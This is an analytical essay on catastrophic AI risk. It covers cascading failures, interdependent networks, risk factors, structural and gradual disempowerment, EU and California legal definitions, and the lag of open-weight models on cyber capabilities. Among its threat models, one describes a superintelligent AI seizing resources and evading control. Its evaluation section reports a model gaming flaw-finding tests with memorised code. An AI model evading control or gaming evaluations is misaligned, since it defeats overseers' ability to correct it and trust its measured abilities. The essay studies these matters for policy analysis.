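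A branching process is the simplest mathematical model of how failures spread. Suppose each failure directly causes *m* further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to an average of *m* failures in the next round and *m*² in the round after that. If *m* is below 1, the average total number of failures, 1 + *m* + *m*² + …, equals 1/(1 − *m*), as lecture notes from Durham University show. This total is 2 when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

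Most cascades are small even when the average size is large. The last column below is based on the assumption that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice when each of many parts has a small chance of failing.

| Further failures caused by each failure (*m*) | Average total | Chance that the total is 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73% |
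| 0.99 | 100 | 67% |

Someone who had seen only a few cascades could hardly tell a system at 0.9 from one at 0.99, because most of the difference in average cascade size comes from rare, very large cascades.

The model also shows why some people would rather work on fragility than on attackers. Lowering *m* from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the average total from 100 to 50, the same effect as preventing half of all initial failures. An equal reduction from 0.5 barely changes the total. The case for repairing systems first is therefore much stronger if they are close to the critical point, where *m* equals 1. Above that point, a cascade may continue until nothing is left to break.

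*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) estimates how close a simulated power grid is to the critical point. It takes *m* to be below 1 for blackouts, since these always stop eventually. The paper counts three kinds of trouble: failed lines, customers who lost power, and parts of the grid that became isolated. Accounting for how each kind leads to the others put the estimate closer to the critical point.

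Studying one system alone can understate how far failures spread. Suppose that each power failure causes, on average, 0.6 further power failures and 0.3 communications failures, and that each communications failure causes 0.6 further communications failures and 0.3 power failures. An analyst who studied only the power grid would expect one power failure to lead to a total of 2.5 failures, including the first. But each failure of either kind causes 0.9 others, so the average total across both systems is 10.

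*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai* (2020), which tests cascade models by simulation, reports a conjecture that power grids drift towards the critical point by themselves, but adds that it is unclear how this would happen. Companies trimming their safety margins, as Manheim describes, could be one mechanism, though he doesn't test it on grids.

### Why linked networks can fail abruptly

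In the branching model, the damage rises steeply but smoothly as *m* approaches 1. Networks that depend on each other can behave worse. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks of equal size with randomly placed links. One might be power stations and the other the computers that control them. Each node, or member of a network, has one partner in the other network. It works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

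The model first removes a random share of the nodes in the first network. Some surviving nodes are cut off from the main body and stop working, which also disables their partners in the second network. Those losses cut off more nodes in the second network, which disables more nodes in the first. The failures continue back and forth until no more nodes fail.

Suppose each node has four links on average. A single network would break into fragments only after losing 75% of its nodes at random. For the linked pair, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give a limit of about 39%. If 30% of the first network fails at the start, about 56% of its nodes still work when the cascade ends. That share falls to about 31% just short of the limit and, in a very large network, to practically zero just beyond it. A single network that had lost 39% of its nodes would still have more than half of its original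 nodes working.

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, also describes how isolated networks break up gradually while interdependent ones can collapse abruptly. An operator who had seen the linked pair cope with the loss of 30% might reasonably but wrongly expect it to cope with the loss of 40%.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few highly connected hubs, which helps a single network withstand random failures, can make a linked pair of networks more vulnerable. Most random failures miss the hubs, but in a linked pair, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has few connections and is easily cut off.

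The model leaves out much of what keeps real systems running. It has no backup generators and no repairs during the cascade. Every node also needs its partner, whereas many real facilities can run for a while without outside power or communications. The 39% limit is therefore not an estimate for any actual grid, but real systems could also have a threshold that smaller failures don't reveal.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

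NotPetya, the most expensive example of a spreading digital failure, began with a Ukrainian tax program. On 27 June 2017, attackers whom the US and British governments later linked to the Russian military used the program's update system to deliver the malicious code. It then spread from computer to computer on its own, partly by using a tool that the US National Security Agency had built to exploit a flaw in Windows and had then lost control of. This was a deliberate vulnerability of the kind Liu and colleagues describe. Microsoft had released a fix three months earlier, but NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter machines that had the fix.

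The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reports that Maersk had lost nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the machine before NotPetya could reach it.

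The CrowdStrike outage caused widespread disruption without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and in many cases could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But the customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, and the insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took far longer because technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The outage also fits Perrow's warning about safety devices, since the software was meant to protect the computers.

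NotPetya spread from one machine to the next, much as in the branching model. CrowdStrike's faulty update made millions of computers fail together because they had the same supplier, which is Manheim's single point of failure. Stronger barriers between machines would have contained much of NotPetya but done little against the CrowdStrike update, which did not spread between computers.

### Does AI make systems more fragile?

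The case for fragility as a source of new risk is stronger if AI makes systems more fragile. The Federation of American Scientists argues that it could, even if AI turns out to be a fairly ordinary technology. The main dangers would then include unreliable AI in important roles and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. Manheim adds that automation takes people out of the process. This can make systems more fragile because people often supply the resilience that technical systems lack, as when the Romanian hospitals went back to paper.

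*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes. It compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect a user less than it seems to.

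Shared errors can make simultaneous failures much more likely without increasing the average number of failures. Suppose ten banks each use an AI model with a 1% daily chance of failing by badly misjudging the market. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day, whether the models are independent or identical. But ten independent models would all fail on the same day about once in 10²⁰ days, while ten copies of one model would do so about once in 100 days. A bank that tested only its own model would miss this difference.

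Shared suppliers create a similar problem. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted services including ChatGPT and X for several hours. Cloudflare attributed the fault to a database change that doubled the size of a file used by its machine-learning system for detecting bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit and the software crashed. The fault was in ordinary code around the AI system, so the outage is weak evidence that AI itself is unreliable. But it shows that AI services can fail at the same time as the websites they might otherwise stand in for.

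In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many financial firms rely on similar AI models or data, they could take increasingly similar positions and make the same trades in a crisis. If they sell together, prices fall further and force others to sell. The committee did not claim that AI had already caused such a crisis.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), by two Federal Reserve economists, provides some contrary evidence. It repeated classic studies of herding with language models in place of human traders. The models relied mostly on their own private information and followed the crowd less than people had. They did herd when the instructions pushed them to maximise profit and following others was the best way to do so. The result reduces the concern that AI traders will copy each other,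 but it is less informative about traders that separately reach the same decision because they use the same model and data.

There is good evidence that AI models share errors and that AI services share suppliers, but much less evidence that AI adoption has already made a catastrophic failure more likely.

### If the shocks were absorbed, where is the danger?

Sceptics can point out that NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage did not cause civilisation to collapse. NotPetya's $10 billion cost was about 0.01% of world economic output that year. Maersk's chairman said its shipping volumes fell by only 20% during the NotPetya outage, because staff found ways to work without their computers. Systems that recover from such shocks may be sturdier than the cascade models imply.

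Past recoveries are a good objection to the claim that collapse is close, but a few of them don't establish much. If the world were already past the critical point, with each failure causing 1.1 others on average, a chain started by a single failure would still die out 82% of the time under the Poisson assumption, and three in a row would die out 56% of the time. A long record is more informative, since the chance of 20 in a row dying out is only 2%. Societies have absorbed far more than 20 shocks, so ordinary failures probably don't normally run out of control. The record is weaker evidence about attacks that hit many places at once, because a linked system can have a threshold that earlier shocks never reached.

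The other objection is that fragile systems are older than AI, so they cannot by themselves explain why the risk would be rising now. Manheim would reply that dependence keeps growing. This is plausible, but he supports it with examples and theory, not measurements of how fast fragility is increasing. The evidence that capabilities explain a recent rise is stronger.

An existing weakness in a system can determine how much harm a new capability does. Suppose that AI raises the number of initial failures from 1 to 10 a year and leaves *m* unchanged. If *m* is 0.5, the average total rises from 2 to 20. If *m* is 0.9, it rises from 10 to 100. AI causes the whole increase in both cases, but the increase is five times as large in the more fragile system. These totals assume that the ten failures happen separately and that people repair the damage from each before the next. If an attacker can cause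 all ten on the same day, the damage could be much more than ten times the damage from a single failure.

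## What do "risk factor" and "systemic risk" mean?

A weak power grid can multiply the harm from an attack without causing the attack. The philosopher Toby Ord named such conditions "risk factors" in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. He distinguishes existential risk factors, which make such a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it, from threats that could cause one themselves, such as an asteroid strike.

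His main example is war between great powers. Such a war might well leave humanity's prospects intact, but the threat of one leads states to build more weapons and makes it harder for them to cooperate against other dangers. To measure a factor, Ord compares the world as it is with a world that lacks the factor:

Contribution of a factor = risk as things stand − risk if the factor were absent

In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#72*, he put the total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six and guessed that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of it, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. He puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%, so by his estimates someone who works on preventing war may be addressing more existential risk than someone who tracks asteroids. These numbers are his rough judgements. The contributions of different factors also overlap,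 as in the invented table of capability and fragility, so they need not sum to the total.

### AI as a risk and as a risk factor

AI can be an existential risk directly, if people lose control of a very capable system, and it can also be a risk factor for other catastrophes. For example, a terrorist might use an AI adviser to make a pathogen, and the pathogen would be the direct cause of death. A risk factor matters mostly through the largest risks it affects. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the century. If AI raised a risk of that size by half, it would add 1 in 60, as much as he attributes to great-power war. He puts the risk from natural pandemics at only about 1 in 10,000, so even a tenfold increase would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

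AI could also raise the risk of war or political breakdown. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord suggested that mass unemployment caused by AI could be a risk factor, because governments unable to support the unemployed might turn to radical policies and become worse at handling other threats. He noted that economists disagree about whether AI will cause lasting unemployment.

Weak institutions can be a risk factor for an AI catastrophe. A regulator with too few experts would make one more likely, as would two governments that distrust each other too much to share warnings, though neither would cause one alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), uses the term "risk amplifiers" for conditions such as competition between developers, corporate indifference and failures of coordination.

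Whether AI is the risk or the risk factor thus depends on which catastrophe an analyst starts with. A pandemic specialist will list AI as a risk factor for pandemics, while an AI specialist will list poor public health services as something that makes AI more dangerous. Both may be describing the same outbreak, and their labels don't indicate which problem contributes more to it.

Ord called risk factors a "dangerous observation" because people could use the idea to relabel whatever they already wanted to work on. Better education, for example, might be a security factor, a condition that lowers existential risk. But many people already work on education, and one more would probably make little difference. Ord's warning also applies to people who prioritize fixing fragile systems, because almost any improvement to a hospital or a court could count as protection against catastrophe. To justify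 a particular improvement, they need to estimate how much risk it would remove.

### Structural risk

Ord's measure describes how much a condition matters, but not how it causes harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, focus on incentives. Analysts had mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a single person or machine. They add a structural perspective, which focuses on the environment in which people make decisions. It is most useful where the risk would stay about the same even if one actor behaved better, for instance because a rival would soon take the same gamble.

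They illustrate this with Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

AI could change incentives in a similar way. It could undermine nuclear deterrence by improving surveillance, the danger Liu and colleagues described. It could also help cyberattackers more than defenders, which would put more pressure on states to break into each other's networks before a crisis and to escalate quickly once one began.

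Existing incentives also affect how people build and use AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. They feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

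In its final report, published after their article, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian. The Board said the probable cause was that the safety driver was looking at her phone instead of the road, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's oversight. Better software or an attentive driver might have prevented the death, so the incentives were only part of the cause.

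Most incidents probably have this kind of mixture. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, treats structural risks as overlapping with misuse and accidents, and warns that a separate category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. It seems better to ask what made the risky choice attractive in each incident. The answer may support either camp, since competition can push an AI company to release a dangerous capability early and can also push a power company to cut its spare capacity.

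### Decisive and accumulative risk

Structural pressures can act for years before anything goes badly wrong. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats this slow build-up as a separate route to existential catastrophe. Under the paper's "decisive hypothesis", an AI system far more capable than people causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under its "accumulative hypothesis", many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

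The decisive pathway has one source, a superintelligent AI pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. The AI spreads through almost every important system and uses each resource it gains to acquire more, so people have less and less chance of stopping it.

The accumulative pathway starts with many AI systems, each causing local trouble. The effects spread from one system to the parts of society connected with it, then combine with effects from elsewhere. Misinformation might reduce trust in government, for example, which would make an economic crisis harder to manage. Each round of disruption leaves society less able to correct itself. Past some threshold, society collapses under a shock it would once have absorbed.

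Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and distrust hinders a joint response. AI systems in health care and communications also start to fail. Riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

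The trigger in this story, an attack that blacks out parts of three continents, requires a very dangerous capability and might cause a catastrophe in a healthy society too. The scenario supports the accumulative hypothesis only if society would have survived the same attack without the earlier decline.

It also needs many things to go wrong together. Ord raised this difficulty about climate change and pandemics in the 80,000 Hours interview. If a catastrophe requires two independent events that each have a 1% chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. If Kasirzadeh's five developments each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all five would be 1 in 100,000.

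A common cause could make the combination much more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments manage AI badly, and that each development has a 60% chance if they do and about a 4.4% chance if they don't. Each one still has an overall chance of about 10%, but the chance of all five is now about 1 in 130. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how closely AI's harms are linked. Kasirzadeh gives reasons to expect links but doesn't measure them.

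#### What would count against it?

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel far, but world economic output was back above its 2019 level by 2021, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. The objection has less force against a weaker claim that she also allows, that the accumulated damage leads to a catastrophe from which humanity might eventually recover.

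Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because the world is complex, and she calls for monitoring and simulations to find warning signs. But she leaves it to later research to identify the critical thresholds and work out how to check such models against evidence. The hypothesis allows for partial recoveries, so until someone specifies a threshold, almost any history short of collapse is compatible with it.

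Researchers could still test parts of the hypothesis. It requires resilience to fall, so it would be less plausible if AI-related disruptions became more common over the next decade but hospitals, markets and elections recovered from each one as quickly as before. It would also be less plausible if trouble in one area rarely worsened trouble in another, or if governments usually responded to early damage with lasting reforms.

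### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow path to existential catastrophe that needs no final shock. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

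People would still have votes, laws and consumer choices, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to weaken too, because control over one institution often depends on another. For instance, companies run largely by AI could use their wealth to influence legislation, and governments that depend less on their citizens could more easily ignore their objections. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or even behaving maliciously.

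This differs from fragility because the economy and the state might work very well by their own measures while people lost their influence over them. Making such institutions more resilient could make them harder to correct.

The argument depends on how much people's influence rests on being needed. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political power in many democracies. Norway stayed democratic after oil gave its government a large income that did not come from taxing wages, although many other oil-rich states are autocracies. These cases suggest that good institutions can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. The comparisons are limited because in each case other people still do most of the work and staff the government.

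### Systemic risk in finance and in AI research

In finance, systemic risk is the chance that trouble spreads through the links between institutions until the whole system fails. For example, a bank with €5 billion of capital may have lent €8 billion to another bank that collapses. If the first bank recovers none of the loan, it becomes insolvent and its own lenders lose money. Cascade models describe this kind of spread.

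Banking regulators look for systemic risk by examining each bank's place in the financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, scores the largest banks on their size, their links to other institutions, how hard it would be to replace their services, their complexity and their business across borders. The score reflects how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. This approach makes hidden connections visible, but it leaves out severe harm that doesn't spread through them. A poisoning that killed thousands of people in one city would be a disaster without being systemic in this sense.

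AI researchers often use "systemic risk" much more broadly. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, apply it to large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, and acknowledge that this departs from its use in finance. They selected 86 documents from 1,781, sorted the risks in them into 13 categories, and identified 50 sources of risk. The categories include loss of control, warfare, economic disruption, discrimination, environmental damage and harm to animals. The sources include opaque models and unclear responsibility for harm.

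The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues covers slow harms with many causes, which someone looking for one dangerous model or one failing institution would miss. However, they recorded the risks discussed in the literature without judging how plausible those risks were. Their definition of "systemic risk" is also too broad to help decide whether catastrophic risk comes from dangerous capabilities or fragile systems, because it includes both AI-assisted weapons and failures of government.

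Grey and Segerie separate misuse from systemic risk. They use "systemic" only for effects that emerge as AI becomes part of society, such as concentrated power, mass unemployment or cascading infrastructure failures. They would class an AI-assisted pandemic as misuse, while Uuk and colleagues would place it under warfare, one of their systemic risks.

### The EU AI Act's capability test

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (quoted by Uuk and colleagues). The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that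 build on the model.

Under the Act, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so exposure counts to some extent. But the test does not cover the state of the hospitals, banks or power grids that might use the model or be attacked with its help.

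The Act's explanatory text comes closer to the financial meaning when it mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. But the influences on risk it lists there mostly concern the model and its distribution, such as autonomy, access to tools, release strategy and how easily safeguards can be removed. "Systemic risk" in the Act is therefore mainly a capability-based category, and the phrase is not evidence that European lawmakers trace AI risk to fragile systems.

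The choice makes sense in rules for AI developers, who can't repair a hospital's network, and the EU has separate laws on the cybersecurity of essential services. But if thousands of companies relied on an older, weaker model, a fault in it could disable all of them at once without counting as a systemic risk under the Act, unless the Commission had designated the model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, names four systemic risks that its signatories must always assess:

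- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, but the fixed list is much closer to the dangerous capabilities in Shevlane and colleagues' proposal than to the 13 categories in the taxonomy. The list omits unemployment, discrimination and environmental damage. The Code also doesn't settle how to measure the risks it names. Jackson and colleagues point out that it calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them.

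### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses the term "catastrophic risk" and attaches numbers to it. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

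- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is low by the standards of research on catastrophes. Chin's example was several million deaths, and Grey and Segerie call a risk "catastrophic" when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. A low threshold is useful because it makes developers plan for harms well short of the worst case.

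The words "materially contribute" allow for other causes, such as a badly protected target, but whether an incident qualifies depends only on what the model does. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in a substantially similar form elsewhere. This exclusion resembles the marginal-risk test Kapoor and colleagues proposed for open-weight models.

Two of its conditions exclude a great deal. One requires a single incident, which rules out accumulated damage of the kind Kasirzadeh describes. The other requires a cyberattack to proceed without meaningful human oversight, which may rule out attacks that a person directs. Even a much larger version of the European telecommunications intrusion might not qualify, because a human attacker gave the agent its orders.

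Three invented cases illustrate how differently the definitions work.

| Case | Systemic risk in finance | Systemic risk in the EU AI Act | Catastrophic risk in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses expert advice from one of the most advanced models to release a pathogen, which kills 1,000 people | Only if financial institutions then bring one another down | Yes | Yes, unless similar advice was publicly available |
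| Many banks rely on the same older, weaker model, sell at the same moment and cause a market collapse | Yes | Probably not, unless the Commission had designated the model | No, because the model did none of the listed things |
| Several of the most advanced models gradually destroy trust in elections over ten years | No, unless it leads to linked financial failures | Possibly, as harm to society as a whole | No, because there is no single incident |

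Of these cases, the market collapse depends most on a fragile system and is the least likely to be covered by the two AI laws. Financial regulators could still act under their own rules, but only if they knew that the banks were all using the same model.

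## How fast do dangerous capabilities spread?

Limits on a dangerous capability are more useful the longer they last. How long they can last depends on how fast the capability spreads from its first developer to many users, a process called diffusion.

### Why an old capability gets cheaper

Developers need a great deal of computing power, or compute, to train an AI model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a given level of performance costs less each year. Chips do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same result. If a developer invests *i* dollars, the two steps combine like this:

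Performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ turns dollars into calculations, and *f*ₐ turns calculations into performance. As both improve, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders can reach levels nobody has reached before.

Suppose models gain some dangerous ability once they pass a certain level of performance. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first. A mid-sized company reaches it after further improvements, and eventually an individual can afford a model that does. By then the first developer has a much more powerful model.

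The cost of training AI to a given level of performance has fallen sharply. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to label images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year.

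If training costs fall threefold each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about 4.2 years, or in about 2.6 years if they fall sixfold each year.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the number of calculations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. Together, these figures imply that the cost of a given performance falls about fourfold a year, with a range of 2.6-fold to 7.5-fold. The cost of the $100 million model would then fall to $1 million in about 3.3 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.9 years. These ranges ignore uncertainty about chips and assume that past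 trends continue. Performance here means how well models predict text, not how well they hack.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that all developers have equal access to new techniques, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Leading companies have raised their spending and kept more of their techniques secret, which helps them stay ahead. But other people can use a leading company's model without paying to train it if the company publishes the model's parameters or a thief steals them. Some specialised tools also take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

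### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models at any given time. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid, whichever model has it.

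Suppose costs fall threefold a year and the leading developer triples its spending every year, starting at $100 million. A rival that always spends $1 million will match the leader's first model 4.2 years after it appears. Matching the second model, trained a year later, will take 5.2 years from when that model appears, and matching the third will take 6.2. The rival falls further behind the frontier each year, but if the leader's first model could help a novice attack a power grid, the rival will still have a model that can do the same 4.2 years later.

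Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Governments could begin by watching large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Restricting a fixed AI capability likewise gets harder each year, because regulators have to monitor more people and smaller purchases of computing power. Toner thinks export controls on chips could limit who builds the enormous computing clusters for frontier models, but would not stop someone with eight chips in a basement.

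The EU AI Act mixes the two kinds of target. Its comparison with the most advanced models follows the frontier, but its presumption at 10²⁵ operations is tied to a fixed amount of computing, which yields more capability every year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 took little more than a quarter as much computing and falls below the threshold, yet it scores 148 to GPT-4's 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

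### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers with small budgets may need years to catch up through cheaper training. Attackers can get a capability much sooner if a well-funded developer publishes an open-weight model that has it, because they don't have to pay for training. For attackers, the relevant lag is the time between the first closed model with a capability and the first open-weight model that matches it.

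Analysts usually measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method and finds that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. Open-weight models might need much more than another 3.4 months to reach 60 if that closed model had made an unusually large jump.

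In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its general index. They scored 8 points lower on average, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of around three months in October 2025.

A change of one month is small compared with the uncertainty about individual models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a confidence interval of 148 to 159. A score of 148 would put it behind GPT-5, which was released more than eight months earlier, and a score of 159 would put it almost level with a closed model released the same week. Averaging over several models reduces this uncertainty,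 and errors that affect open and closed models alike cancel out when their scores are compared.

General scores may also be a poor guide to a particular danger, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, estimates that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

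AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, to test skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. AISI then had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older. That older model had not been at the frontier itself, so V4-Pro was probably more than seven months behind the frontier on this test.

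The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore a poor guide to whether an attack would succeed against a well-run company, but these limits matter less for comparing models tested under the same conditions. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

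The newest estimate, from October 2026, is a little longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The scores come from Epoch AI's cyber version of the general index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of these test whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

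| Published | Measured by | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks, for two models | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Cyber benchmarks, for GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Anthropic's comparison suggests a shorter lag for one important skill, building exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It found that GLM-5.3, released in August, was also strong at this. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test using flaws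 in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance.

If Lee and Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months is measured from August, GLM-5.3 would match closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Both results could be right, since a model can match another on one test and trail it on the rest. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Anthropic's figures come from one test, so Lee and Barry's broader comparison is probably the better estimate of the overall gap in hacking ability.

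All these scores may also overstate how well models handle unfamiliar software. In Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular describes tests in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws planted in publicly available programs. Code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so it is unclear whether this makes the measured lag too short or too long.

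Even when the lag is short, the difference in ability can be large. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, but the best American closed models reached step 28.5.

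### The adaptation buffer

Toner accepts that AI may enable catastrophic attacks, but thinks it is unrealistic to keep a fixed capability out of attackers' hands indefinitely. She would use the time before it spreads to prepare defences. She calls this time the adaptation buffer, and it has two parts:

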